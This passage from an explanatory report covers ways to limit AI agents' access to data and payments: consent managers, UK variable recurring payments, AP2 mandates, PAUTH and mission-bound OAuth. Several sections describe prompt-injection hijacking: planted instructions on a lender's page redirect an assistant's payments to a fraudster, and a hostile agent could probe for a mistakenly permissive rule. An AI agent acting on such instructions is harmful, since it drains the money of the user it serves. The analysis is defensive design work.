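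Seeing all consents in one place becomes more useful as people use more agents. Someone with three assistants and a dozen services could have 36 connections to track. But Indian law does not require companies to use consent managers. Mondaq's *Consent Managers under India's DPDP Act and DPDP Rules* notes that companies can keep collecting consent directly, although sectors that move a lot of data between organisations, such as finance and health, may come to prefer a manager. Until most companies join, the dashboard will show only some consents, and someone who assumes it is complete could unknowingly leave an assistant connected.

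Routing many people's permissions through one consent manager concentrates risk. When the manager's systems fail, agents that depend on it cannot get new permissions. An intruder who could forge approvals might release every customer's data at once, and Hardt's security considerations list the person server as a high-value target. Because the manager cannot read the data that passes through it, a thief could read less directly. But seven years of consent records would still reveal which lenders, clinics and apps a person had dealt with, and which they had turned down.

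Consent managers also need a source of revenue. The rules set no prices, but they require an applicant to have adequate "earning prospects". Few people are likely to pay to manage their own consents, so the obvious customers are the companies that want the data. A manager paid for each consent would earn more when people agreed, even though it owes a duty to people who might do better to refuse. Karmakar, in an opinion piece for the consent-software company Didomi, writes of a race to become a "tolling agent" for Indians' data.

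Per-request fees could also make agents' permissions broader. An assistant should ask for a little access at a time, but each request would incur a charge, so its operator would save money by asking for everything at the start. A flat subscription or a fee based on the amount of data shared would avoid this.

The manager also becomes a gatekeeper, because it decides which companies may join its platform, and the rules do not require it to admit a small agent operator. Customers have some leverage because the platform must be interoperable and a machine-readable record should make it easier to switch managers. AAuth lets the person choose the server and requires no agreement between servers and services, although in practice banks might accept only a few well-known servers.

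If a borrower uses one assistant and one bank, a dashboard at the bank would let them cut off the assistant's access without relying on the assistant or adding another company. A separate consent manager starts to be worthwhile when several agents use sensitive data from many places, and only if the agents' operators do not own the manager.

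## Payment permissions with limits

The Account Aggregator artefact and India's registered consent managers cover only data, so the borrower's 5,000-rupee valuation fee needs a separate permission. A payment mandate permits payments within stated limits, such as an amount, a payee and a period.

Mistakes add up differently when an agent pays than when it reads. An assistant that fetches the same six months of statements twice learns nothing new the second time, but if it pays the fee twice, the borrower loses an extra 5,000 rupees. Both mistakes are hard to undo, since nobody can recall statements that a stranger has copied, and an instant transfer may be gone before she notices it. But because payments are amounts of money, a bank can cap each one, add them up and refuse any that would go past a set total. The harm from a leaked bank statement can't be added up this way, because one line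 showing a payment to a clinic may matter more to her than a thousand grocery purchases.

A good payment mandate can limit in advance how much the user can lose, which a permission to read cannot do. Most other actions fall between these two. A mail service can limit an agent to ten messages a day, but the number of messages is a poor guide to the harm, because one message can do more harm than the other nine.

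### The UK's variable recurring payments

In the UK, variable recurring payments (VRPs) let a customer approve a series of future payments without fixing their dates or amounts. Open Banking's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2026) describes VRPs that need the customer's approval only once, at the start of the series. As with account data, an authorised company files a consent record with the customer's bank, the customer approves it there, and the record sets the limits that the OAuth scope cannot.

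Suppose a customer in Britain lets her assistant pay her energy supplier up to £150 at a time and £200 a month until the end of June. With the field names from Open Banking's *Domestic VRP consents*, the main part of the record might be:

```json
{
  "ControlParameters": {
    "ValidFromDateTime": "2026-12-07T00:00:00+00:00",
    "ValidToDateTime": "2027-06-30T00:00:00+00:00",
    "MaximumIndividualAmount": {"Amount": "150.00", "Currency": "GBP"},
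    "PeriodicLimits": [
      {
        "PeriodType": "Month",
        "PeriodAlignment": "Calendar",
        "Amount": "200.00",
        "Currency": "GBP"
      }
    ],
    "PSUInteractionTypes": ["OffSession"]
  },
  "Initiation": {
    "CreditorAccount": {
      "Name": "Example Energy",
      "Identification": "(the supplier's account number)"
    }
  }
}
```

"OffSession" means that the customer is absent when the payment happens. The record must have a limit per payment and at least one limit per period. It can have up to six period limits (day, week, fortnight, month, half-year and year), and banks must support all six. Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs* explains that if each bank chose how many to support, payment companies would have to design for the least capable bank. The end date is optional, and a consent without one stays active even if nobody uses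 it for more than a year.

The customer has more control over a payment permission than over a consent to read her data, which she can only accept or refuse. The payment company must let her set the limits or change the ones it suggests.

Each payment then goes through these steps:

1. The payment company can ask the bank whether the account has enough money, and the bank answers yes or no.
2. The company submits a payment order under the consent.
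3. The bank compares the payee, amount and date with the record, and adds the amount to what it has already paid in each period.
4. If the payment would break a limit, or the customer has withdrawn access, the bank must reject it.
5. Otherwise the bank pays immediately. It may ask her to authenticate again only in exceptional cases, such as suspected fraud.
6. The company tells her that it has initiated the payment.

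The company must not submit an order outside the limits, and the bank must not execute one, so the limits hold even if the company fails to check. Withdrawing consent stops only later payments. The standard has no way to cancel an order the company has already initiated.

A fixed payee is the best protection against a hijacked agent. If the borrower's mandate had named one valuer's account, the instructions planted on a lender's page could not have made the agent send 4,900 rupees to a fraudster. But a fixed payee also rules out any task in which the agent must find the payee. Open Banking describes another version of VRPs in which the payee is chosen at each payment. The payment company then authenticates the customer itself, under a contract with the bank, which is little help to an agent working overnight while the customer is asleep.

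Competition rules require nine UK banks to offer VRPs, but only for moving money between a customer's own accounts. Payments to businesses come under a newer commercial scheme. banq's *Commercial VRP & UKPI* (2026), a vendor's guide, reports that the scheme opened on June 2 for sectors such as utilities, government and charities, and that general online shopping was due in the second half of the year. According to Yapily, a company that connects businesses to banks, the scheme requires limits that reflect what a customer would reasonably expect to pay. This rule resembles Sahamati's caps on data requests, and it stops a company from asking for £5,000 a month to pay a £100 bill.

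AI agents have begun to pay from UK bank accounts. On November 27, the payments company TrueLayer announced a demonstration with the pizza chain Papa Johns and banks including Lloyds and NatWest. The chain's own agent helped a customer order, then paid from the bank account she had linked.

### What a monthly cap allows

A borrower with a payment cap of 10,000 rupees a month could still lose 20,000 rupees in two days, before she notices a problem, if the cap resets between those days.

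Suppose an Indian scheme let the payee vary but otherwise counted payments as UK banks do. On December 7 the borrower gives her assistant a mandate for up to 5,000 rupees per payment and 10,000 per calendar month. She makes no payments under it in January until the 31st, when the assistant reads a page with planted instructions and sends two payments of 5,000 rupees to a fraudster. The monthly total resets at midnight, and on February 1 the assistant sends two more, bringing the loss to 20,000 rupees without exceeding either limit.

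The loss would be slightly smaller at the end of December, because the UK standard prorates a calendar limit when a consent starts partway through a period. The consent would cover 25 of December's 31 days, so that month's limit would be about 8,065 rupees, and the loss over New Year would be at most 18,065 rupees.

If each month is counted from the day she gave consent, the same problem occurs on a different date. The table shows the most the assistant could spend over each of two pairs of days if it had spent nothing earlier in those months.

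| Limits, besides 5,000 rupees per payment | January 31 and February 1 | February 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 per calendar month | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 per month counted from the 7th | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Both monthly limits together | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 per calendar month and 5,000 per day | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Using both monthly limits closes the gap because the two limits never reset on the same day. However, UK banks may refuse a consent that counts the same kind of period in two ways. A daily limit is easier to get, and 5,000 rupees a day still leaves room for the valuation fee. But it only slows the loss, since the assistant could still spend 20,000 rupees from January 30 to February 2. The extra two days help if the borrower gets and reads a notification for each payment.

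A rolling limit, such as 10,000 rupees in any 30 consecutive days, would prevent the doubling, but the UK standard doesn't offer one, nor does it offer a limit on total spending over the life of a consent. For a short task, the simplest remedy is an end date that falls before the monthly total resets.

Giving several consents can also multiply the possible loss. Banks treat each consent separately, even when all of them pay the same company, so three mandates of 10,000 rupees a month allow 30,000 in total. Someone with three agents would need a limit on the account itself to cap their combined spending. Refunds do not restore the allowance, so an agent stuck in a loop of buying and returning goods will eventually have to stop.

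### How AP2 authorises a purchase

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed for agents that choose the seller. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the design assumes that preventing prompt injection is not feasible and treats every AI model as a potential attacker. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, therefore requires ordinary code to perform every check, even at a company that uses an AI model to communicate.

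AP2 authorises a purchase with two signed documents. The *checkout mandate* covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The *payment mandate* covers the payment and goes to the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment (a digital wallet, for example). The user approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls, so an AI model cannot alter what the user sees.

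Suppose a valuer accepts AP2 and the borrower is at her phone. AP2's *Flow Examples* gives this sequence:

1. *The cart.* The assistant chooses a valuation, and the valuer signs a description of it that includes the price.
2. *The draft.* The assistant fills in both mandates for this purchase.
3. *The signature.* The trusted surface shows her the mandates. She confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and it signs them.
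4. *The payment check.* The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and gives the assistant a payment token for this purchase.
5. *The purchase check.* The assistant sends the token and the checkout mandate to the valuer, who verifies that the mandate matches the signed description and then requests payment.
6. *The match.* The valuer's payment processor verifies that the payment belongs to this purchase. Both mandates contain a hash of the signed description, so nobody can attach the payment to something else.
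7. *The receipts.* The processor and the valuer return signed receipts.

If she will be away, she approves *open* mandates in advance, which set limits instead of specifying a final purchase. They also include the assistant's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the assistant's private key. When the assistant finds a suitable valuation, it fills in *closed* mandates for that purchase and signs them itself. The valuer and the credential provider receive both sets and check that the closed mandates stay within the limits of the open ones.

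| | Borrower present | Borrower absent |
|---|---|---|
| What she approves | A particular purchase at a particular price | Limits on what the assistant may buy and pay |
| What the assistant does | Drafts the mandates for her to approve | Fills in and signs the final mandates |
| What the merchant verifies | The mandate matches the cart | The same, and the cart is within her limits on merchants and items |
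| What the credential provider verifies | The payment mandate carries a signature it trusts | The same, and the payment is within her limits on amount, payee and date |

A merchant or credential provider can also reject the closed mandates with an `unresolved_constraint` error and bring her back to approve the final purchase. A merchant might do this if her request was too vague to match to a product. The OAuth flow described earlier has no equivalent step when the token is already broad enough.

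An AP2 signature does not always prove that the borrower agreed. If she has a credential from an independent issuer, such as her bank, the trusted surface signs with a key tied to her. But AP2 also allows merchants and credential providers to trust the agent operator's key instead. One company may play several or all of the roles in AP2, and the trusted surface can be part of the assistant's own app. When the operator runs that surface and signs with its own key, the mandate is only the operator's statement that she agreed, much like a consent record held by a consent manager that the operator owns.

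The rule against spending twice has a similar weakness. Unless an open mandate allows repeated payments, the assistant may reuse it only after receiving a signed rejection of its previous attempt. The specification relies mainly on the non-AI part of the assistant's software to enforce this. Credential providers may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to. Sound code would stop a hijacked model from spending twice, but a dishonest operator could change that code.

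For repeated payments, AP2 offers a total budget that does not reset each month, which would prevent the month-end loss. This budget works only if someone keeps a running total, as a bank does for a VRP. A merchant cannot do this because it does not see what the assistant has spent elsewhere.

Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent has the same goal as AP2 and is meant to work alongside it. It links a cardholder's identity, her instructions and the agent's purchase in one signed record, and shows each company only the parts it needs. AP2 covers the whole exchange between agent, merchant and wallet, while Verifiable Intent focuses on the signed record. That record would help a bank establish what the cardholder had agreed to but, like an AP2 mandate, it cannot show that the agent chose well.

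### The valuation fee as a mandate

The borrower does not know which valuer she will need, so she would sign an open mandate. With the limits defined in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, its contents might be:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "INR",
      "max": 500000
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
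      "allowed": [
        {"id": "valuer-1", "name": "First Valuer"},
        {"id": "valuer-2", "name": "Second Valuer"}
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.execution_date",
      "not_before": "2026-12-07T00:00:00Z",
      "not_after": "2026-12-31T23:59:59Z"
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "(hash of the open checkout mandate)"
    }
  ],
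  "cnf": {"jwk": "(the assistant's public key)"},
  "exp": 1798761599
}
```

The maximum is 500,000 because AP2 defines this field in the currency's smallest unit, and a rupee has 100 paise. The specification is inconsistent, though, because its example writes a maximum of 100.50 dollars as `100.50`. A developer who copied the example could set a limit a hundred times too low, and one who read the field as whole rupees could let the assistant pay 500,000 rupees instead of 5,000.

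The mandate has no recurrence term, so it covers one payment. The list of payees is the difficult part. Without it, the assistant could pay 4,900 rupees to a fraudster instead of a valuer. To write the list, the borrower needs someone to tell her which valuers to include. The lender is the best source because it decides whose valuations it will accept, but she could then sign the mandate only after the assistant had found a lender.

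A separate checkout mandate would describe the service. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines limits on merchants and on items, which it matches by product identifier. This works better for shoes with a catalogue number than for a home valuation, because each valuer invents their own identifier. Another weakness is that the merchant performs this check. An honest valuer would catch an assistant's mistake, but a fraudster would confirm that his product was a home valuation even if it wasn't.

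| Term in the borrower's instruction | Can a payment system check it? |
|---|---|
| At most 5,000 rupees | Yes, the credential provider compares the amounts |
| A payee on her list | Yes, if the list identifies each payee reliably |
| Paid in December | Yes, the credential provider compares the dates |
| One payment only | Yes, if the credential provider remembers earlier payments |
| For a home valuation | Only by trusting the merchant's label |
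| Only if a lender requires it | No, because the lender takes no part in the payment |
| The right valuer for this loan | No, because no field describes what makes a valuer suitable |

Some of the unchecked terms could become checkable. AP2 lets developers define new limits if they specify the data and the exact test. For example, a lender could sign a statement that it requires a valuation and accepts five named valuers. A new limit could then require the assistant to present that statement with the mandate, so the credential provider could check the lender's signature and the valuer's name. The provider still could not check whether a cheaper valuer on the list would have done the job as well.

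According to AP2, an agent may choose badly, but the protocol's limits bound the worst financial outcome. That is right for a single mandate with a maximum, but the limits protect the borrower less if the maximum is high or the borrower has signed several mandates.

### Agent payments on India's UPI network

The borrower would probably pay a valuer through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment network. AP2's first version focuses on cards, and its documentation lists UPI among the methods to support later.

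*India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) describes a framework that the National Payments Corporation of India had prepared by September to let agents make small payments without separate approval. The report relies on unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. According to the report, frequent, cheap purchases such as groceries are expected to come first, followed by orders that an agent places when a price drops.

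The framework would combine two existing tools. UPI Circle lets an account holder delegate payment authority to another user, and Reserve Pay lets her set aside money for several later payments. Banks currently limit each reservation to about $105 and 90 days, though these limits may change for agents.

Reserving money protects the borrower more firmly than a monthly cap. If she sets aside 5,000 rupees, the assistant cannot spend more than that from the reserve, and the amount does not renew each month. But she cannot use the money for anything else in the meantime. This is reasonable for one valuation, but reserving enough for every task would be a burden on someone with little in her account. The reserve also does not ensure that the assistant pays the right valuer.

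### Who bears the loss

Suppose the borrower's mandate has no list of payees, and the assistant pays 4,900 rupees to a fraudster or to an honest valuer her lender will not accept. She wants her money back even though the payment passed every check.

The UK's Open Banking rules for variable recurring payments (VRPs) treat a customer as having explicitly consented to each payment in a series if the payee is fixed and the amounts have clear limits. She might therefore struggle to call one of those payments unauthorised. This is fair for an energy bill, since she knows who will get the money. An AI agent that chooses its own payee does not meet the condition, so if it paid a fraudster, the same reasoning would not show that she had agreed to the payment.

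AP2 does not specify who is liable for a mistaken purchase. Its executive summary lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment network as possibilities. The protocol provides signed evidence for disputes but leaves the payment networks to decide liability.

Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a June 16 debate hosted by the Fintech Foundation and Vanderbilt Law School. It notes that the law has no recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. Several participants still saw agent payments as a development of existing problems, since courts have long dealt with human intermediaries and automated trading.

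One of their examples is an agent with a £200 limit that finds the right product for £202. A payment system that enforces the limit would refuse the payment. The participants also expected lawsuits over agents that run up large costs while legitimately pursuing what the user asked for. A per-purchase limit of £200 would not prevent those costs if every purchase were £190.

The case for leaving the loss with the customer is that she chose the limits. The bank and the merchant relied on them, and neither could have known she would dislike the result. If she could reverse any purchase by saying it went against her wishes, merchants would refuse to deal with agents. According to the meeting's notes, liability is relatively clear where a consumer has given an agent a defined mandate, which supports part of this argument.

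But that assumes she understood the mandate. Participants worried that people would not understand what they were agreeing to, especially once agents agree terms in open-ended conversation. They largely dismissed disclosure as a remedy because people do not read it. A customer who accepts a suggested limit of 10,000 rupees a month probably hasn't worked out what could happen on January 31.

The case for making the agent operator pay is stronger when planted instructions caused the loss. The operator chose the model, can test it against attacks and can spread the cost over many customers, none of whom could have inspected the software. Because the mandate has a limit, the operator also knows the most it might owe for each customer, which makes the risk easier to insure. Participants brought up insurance for higher-value transactions and a duty on agents to act in the consumer's best interests.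 The customer could still reasonably bear the cost of an ordinary disappointment, such as a valuer who was competent but slow. In practice it may be hard to tell whether a bad choice came from an attack, a fault in the model or a vague instruction.

Responsibility is easier to assign when a merchant supplies the agent. Participants thought a large merchant would be responsible for an agent it deployed to help customers shop on its site. By that reasoning, a pizza chain would be responsible if its assistant placed a mistaken order. Responsibility is hardest to assign when the customer runs open-source software herself, because there may be no operator to pay.

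Participants warned that if regulators can reach only banks and other financial companies, those companies will bear the burden while the makers of agents and protocols escape it. A bank that expects to pay for other companies' mistakes has a good reason to block agents altogether.

The UK government has signalled that its coming payments legislation will address agents. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported in October that the Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Until those rules exist, the outcome of many disputes over payments within limits will probably depend on terms of service that the operator writes.

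## Permission for tasks that cannot be specified in advance

The borrower could not name a valuer when she signed her payment mandate, because her assistant had not yet found a lender. Other permissions run into the same difficulty whenever an agent works out its steps as it goes:

1. A service can enforce only limits stated in terms it can check.
2. An open-ended task does not reveal in advance which operations it will need.
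3. A permission fixed at the start will therefore be wider than the task needs, too narrow to finish it, or in need of repeated renewal.

McGuinness gives the example of a salesperson whose agent is preparing a brief for a customer's renewal. The agent starts with the company's customer records, then finds it needs billing history from another system. If she gave it broad approval at the start, it could keep extending its access without showing her what had changed. If it had to ask her before using each new system, she would see every change, but the agent could do little on its own.

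### How far the premises hold

The first premise is nearly self-evident. A server can check a request against a list of operations, resources and conditions, but not against an instruction like "prepare the renewal notes for these accounts". More terms can be made checkable, for instance if lenders sign statements of what they require. A service could also use an AI model to assess whether a request suits the task, though the model might be wrong and the agent's own text might influence the result.

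The second premise, that tasks cannot be specified in advance, is true of fewer tasks than the argument suggests. Anyone could list beforehand the steps for paying a known bill or moving a meeting. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of 100 simulated tasks, 71 of which already contained every detail a service needed to check the agent's work. Researchers wrote those tasks for testing, so the share in real use could be quite different.

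Users can also set limits on some tasks without knowing exactly what the agent will need to access. When an agent reconciles a customer's ledger, it may not be possible to list in advance which invoices it will open, but the user can still restrict it to that customer's records for a particular quarter and set a maximum adjustment.

Nor does a task always need one particular set of permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, imagine an assistant preparing a report. It could process approved records locally, or fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests even though the first would do the job with less disclosure. They would have the agent look for a plan π that is good enough and satisfies

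*A(π) ⊆ G*

where *A(π)* is the set of permissions the plan requires and *G* is the set already granted. An agent that reaches a limit should therefore look for another route before requesting more access. This will not always work, since there may be no adequate plan within the grant, and finding one may itself require access.

The danger of a permission that is too wide therefore depends on how far it exceeds what the task needs. One that covers a few unnecessary invoices is much less dangerous than one that covers a whole mailbox.

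### When the purpose changes midway

FDX describes a customer who lets an AI assistant read her current account for budgeting, then asks it whether she is paying too much for insurance. The assistant decides that it needs her full account history, including insurance payments it does not have permission to see. A conventional app with a fixed purpose would need a new registration and a new consent for this request, but the assistant is a single app whose purpose depends on what she asks next.

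Apps with several functions already have a milder version of this problem, and some request every scope they might use. FDX argues that agents differ because the new purpose may be one that neither the developer nor the customer anticipated when the customer consented.

Tasks that cannot be specified in advance strain purpose limitation, the rule that a company may use personal data only for the purpose it stated. If the assistant's operator states "budgeting", a question about insurance falls outside the purpose, but "help with your finances" would cover almost everything. India's Account Aggregators would require a separate consent for each purpose, which keeps the rule meaningful but requires another approval from the user.

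Purpose limitation mainly protects people from companies that collect data for one reason and use it for another, but in this case the customer changed the purpose herself. Her question is good evidence that she wants her insurance checked, but not that she would share years of transactions to get an answer. Her payments to insurers over the past year might be enough for the check. An assistant that brought up insurance unprompted would have much weaker grounds for using her data, especially if its operator earned commission from insurers.

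Reuse of data is harder to control than new access. If the user next asks whether she could afford a larger mortgage, the assistant may be able to answer from transactions it already holds, without making a request that the bank could refuse.

Permissions that are too narrow also create a security risk. FDX warns that agents may go back to logging in with customers' passwords if the official interface cannot accommodate the agents' changing needs. The bank would then have no record of what the access was for.

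### Asking for access in stages

This problem predates AI agents. In a Google draft, *OAuth 2.0 Incremental Authorization*, Denniss (2018) warned that requesting every scope an application might need leads to excessive permissions and a worse approval screen. The remedy was to request scopes as needed, as MCP clients now can. In the insurance example, the customer would see a request for access to more transactions just after asking her question, when she could easily judge whether it made sense. But an agent working overnight would have to wait for her to approve the request.

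A newer draft, *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope* (Parecki, 2026), proposes that the server tell an application when its refresh token covers more permissions than its current access token. The application can then obtain greater access when it needs it, without waiting for another approval. Narrow access tokens limit what a thief gains by stealing one, but the user has still approved the wider set of permissions, and a hijacked agent that can use the refresh token can obtain all of them.

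Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first, because choosing a plan may require less access than carrying it out. The agent would use what it learned to find a plan within its existing permission, and would ask separately for any further access. The insurance assistant might begin with a list of payees and then request the amounts paid to insurers. Even the list of payees could be sensitive, so the exploratory permission also needs limits.

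### Deriving the permission from the task's wording

Staged access still gives permission for kinds of operation rather than specific ones. Sharma and colleagues want services to check every detail of each operation, including the amount and recipient. Rich Authorization Requests can state such details, but only if the application knows them when it requests permission. Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization (PAUTH), the design Sharma and colleagues propose, instead derives the permitted operations from the user's own sentence describing the task.

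In the main example, a user tells her agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. *The task.* She reviews and signs the text, and the agent sends it to both banks.
2. *The translation.* An AI model at each bank turns the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The bank never runs this program.
3. *The slice.* Ordinary code extracts the part of the program that determines the request this bank should expect. Sharma and colleagues call the result a slice.
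4. *The evidence.* The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars in a signed "envelope" that records how it produced the figure.
5. *The check.* The agent asks Chase to pay 300 dollars and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, calculates a quarter of it and accepts the request.

In simplified form, Chase's slice is:

```
let balance = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
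assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", balance / 4)
```

If planted instructions make the agent request 301 dollars or name a different recipient, the request no longer matches, and Chase asks the user about it. She didn't need to know the 300 dollar figure in advance, because her sentence already determined how to calculate it. This answers part of the second premise.

PAUTH cannot do the same for a choice that depends on an AI model's judgement or on text the server cannot interpret by fixed rules. If the task is to e-mail the third address in a file, the slice marks the address as unpredictable and no actual address will match it, so the service prompts the user. The agent can avoid that interruption by reading the file first and adding the address to the task text, highlighted for her to confirm. A hijacked agent could insert a thief's address instead, and she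 would be protected only if she noticed.

The borrower's task contains several such choices, including which valuer suits her loan. PAUTH also bases its rules on the tools available when she submits the task, so the task would have to be registered again if her assistant later found another lender. Her bank would also read the full text of the task and learn that she was shopping for a loan. Sharma and colleagues regard this disclosure as unavoidable, since a server cannot check whether an agent is following a task without access to that task.

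### What the AuthBench experiment found

The team tested PAUTH on AuthBench, a benchmark built on AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated tasks. They added five shopping tasks that are difficult mainly because the agent must coordinate a shop and a bank. In one, the agent must buy the cheapest item under 80 dollars and pay by bank transfer. The bank accepts the payment only if signed replies from the shop show that the item met the budget, that the agent added it to the cart, and that the cart total equals the payment.

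| Suite | Tasks | Adversarial calls |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 52 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 19 | 73 |
| Workspace | 40 | 205 |
| Travel | 20 | 200 |
| Shopping | 5 | 104 |
| Total | 100 | 634 |

The experiment compared the original task wording with refined wording that filled in missing details. In one original task, the agent must invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels". The refined version includes her name, her e-mail address and two channels. For each task, the researchers replayed the correct steps and then sent adversarial calls that changed an amount or recipient, used an unrelated tool, or tried to skip a condition.

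| Wording | Tasks authorized without asking the user | Adversarial calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Refined | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Blocked" means the service would ask the user, so a careless yes could still let a bad call through. The results were the same in AgentDojo and in OpenClaw, a separate agent program that connected to the services over a network. GPT-4.1 was the main translator, and three other models made no errors on the subsets they translated. Translation cost 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, which each participating service would pay separately. Without PAUTH, a user who wanted the same assurance would have to check every call, and 44 of the tasks needed at least three calls.

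PAUTH has a clear advantage over ordinary OAuth scopes, which do not limit amounts or recipients. The paper does not report testing it against payment mandates or other structured limits. The adversarial calls also did not include a repeat of a correct payment, which could cost the borrower a second valuation fee.

The larger limitation is that refining the tasks removed much of the difficulty this section addresses. The perfect score shows that services can keep an agent within a well-specified task, even when nobody knows the amounts beforehand. The other 29 original tasks are closer to open-ended work, and PAUTH fell back on asking the user for those.

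### Policies in place of scopes

A policy can set conditions that a service checks at every request. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026), a draft by staff at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, would make policies the main form of permission and scopes an optional outer limit. The agent proposes a policy in Rego, a language for access rules. One example policy lets the agent add items to a shopping cart if the amount is 50 or less. The authorization server checks the policy and shows its interpretation to the user. If the user agrees, the agent receives a token that points to the policy, and the service checks each request against that policy.

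When a service refuses a request, it can return a structured description of the permission required, which the agent uses to write a new proposal. This would help with unfamiliar services. But a hostile service could describe far more access than the task needs, and the agent might pass that request on to its user.

A policy can cover cases that nobody listed, provided that someone foresaw the relevant condition. For example, a limit of "at most 50 per item, before six o'clock" can apply to a product the agent has not yet found. The service cannot apply a policy that permits "whatever this task turns out to need", because it has no way to test whether a request meets that condition.

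The user also approves an interpretation, not the Rego code itself, so any exception in the code that the interpretation omits still takes effect. Liu and colleagues distrust the AI model but trust the rest of the agent's software, whereas PAUTH assumes the whole agent could be hostile. This version of Liu and colleagues' draft expired in September.

Even when a policy is correct, the credential issued under it can permit more than the policy does. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this accurately, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service validates the credential correctly and would deliver the summary to Bob.

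### A mission that outlives its tokens

A salesperson may cancel a renewal brief while the tokens issued for it still work. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes tying those tokens to a lasting record of the task, called a mission. The agent submits a structured description with a goal, the systems it needs, any constraints and an end date. The authorization server derives a set of permissions from this description, and a person approves them. The server then records the mission, with hashes that expose later changes to the description or the permissions.

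In the draft's example, an agent reconciles a quarter's invoices and posts small adjustments. Only part of the description affects what it may do:

| In the description | In the resulting permissions |
|---|---|
| Read only invoices from the third quarter | Read invoices issued from July to September |
| Post journal entries under 500 dollars | Write journal entries of at most 500 dollars each |
| Success means reconciling every invoice | Nothing |
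| The purpose is reconciliation | Nothing |

Each token must stay within the approved permissions, and the server issues new tokens only while the mission is active. If someone revokes the mission, existing tokens keep working until they expire, unless the service checks the mission's current state.

For open-ended tasks, McGuinness recommends limits that hold whatever the agent finds, such as one customer, a maximum amount and read-only access with named exceptions. The agent does not need to know the individual invoices in advance. If it needs a new system, someone must approve a wider successor mission, so the salesperson's agent would still have to stop and ask for the billing history.

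The draft includes the purpose for people to read and forbids servers to use it to grant, widen or withhold access. An agent with a reconciliation mission could therefore read the permitted invoices for another reason. McGuinness leaves checks on individual actions to a separate layer. An experimental companion draft covers limits on total spending, so the core design would allow any number of 500-dollar entries.

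In *AAuth Mission*, Hardt (2026) makes the opposite choice by having a mission authority check every later authorization against the mission. That authority could decide that billing history belongs in a renewal brief and approve access without interrupting the salesperson. This flexibility is useful, but it makes the limit only as reliable as the person or system that interprets the mission.

### Ending the permission with the task

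The DRCF (2026), a forum of UK regulators, lists "intent-expiry" among the ideas from its meetings with companies. Under this approach, an agent's authority to find a mortgage would end once the customer had secured one. That fits the task better than having customers reconfirm every 90 days, as the UK does.

The service enforcing the permission may not know when the task has ended. The borrower's bank, for example, may play no part in her new loan. Her assistant could report that it had finished, but an attacker who had hijacked it would have a reason to block the report. A signed notice from the lender would be better evidence, although the parties would have to agree whether "secured" meant an offer, a signed contract or the release of the money. If she gave up looking, no lender would send a notice.

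An earlier version of McGuinness's mission architecture included a "completed" state, but the core of the July draft has only active, revoked and expired states and leaves completion to an optional companion. A sensible arrangement would combine a fixed end date with a completion signal that could end the permission earlier but never extend it. If the signal never came, the permission would still end on the fixed date, and a false signal would end it too early. Neither the date nor the signal would help with an instruction to "keep track of all my finances", which has no natural end, so permission for such a standing task needs periodic renewal.

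### Who translates the task

PAUTH, policies and missions all need someone or something to turn a request into rules. They differ in what the user can check before those rules take effect.

| Design | What translates the task | What the user sees before approving |
|---|---|---|
| PAUTH | An AI model at each service | The task text |
| Rego policies | The agent, which proposes the policy | The authorization server's interpretation of it |
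| Mission-Bound OAuth | The authorization server, possibly with an AI model | The resulting permissions, with the goal as context |

If a model misreads the task and produces the wrong rule, the service enforces that rule as strictly as a correct one. This could happen in one of PAUTH's published examples, where a user who has moved house gives the agent her new landlord's account number and asks it to update her rent payment. The rule in the example looks for a scheduled payment that already goes to the new landlord. If her payment still went to the old one, the bank would find no match and would query the update even though it was correct.

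In the same task, the user asks for a refund of "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The rule selects the first incoming payment of 10.00 among her ten most recent transactions and does not check whether the sender is her friend. If someone else had also sent her 10.00, the bank could approve a refund to that person instead. Two of the researchers inspected the rules for all 100 tasks and judged every one faithful.

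Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors will overwhelmingly cause needless questions rather than harmful payments. A mistaken rule would permit a bad call only if it matched that call's exact details, which is unlikely by chance. This is a good argument about random mistakes. But the paper also notes, when explaining how agents can avoid interruptions, that an agent can read the task and imitate the servers' translation. A hostile agent could do this to look for a mistaken rule, then send exactly the call it allows.

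Translation can also drop a limit. In an example from McGuinness's earlier architecture, a user wants to schedule a meeting with Dana. The sample permission excludes executives' calendars but does not restrict the meeting to Dana.

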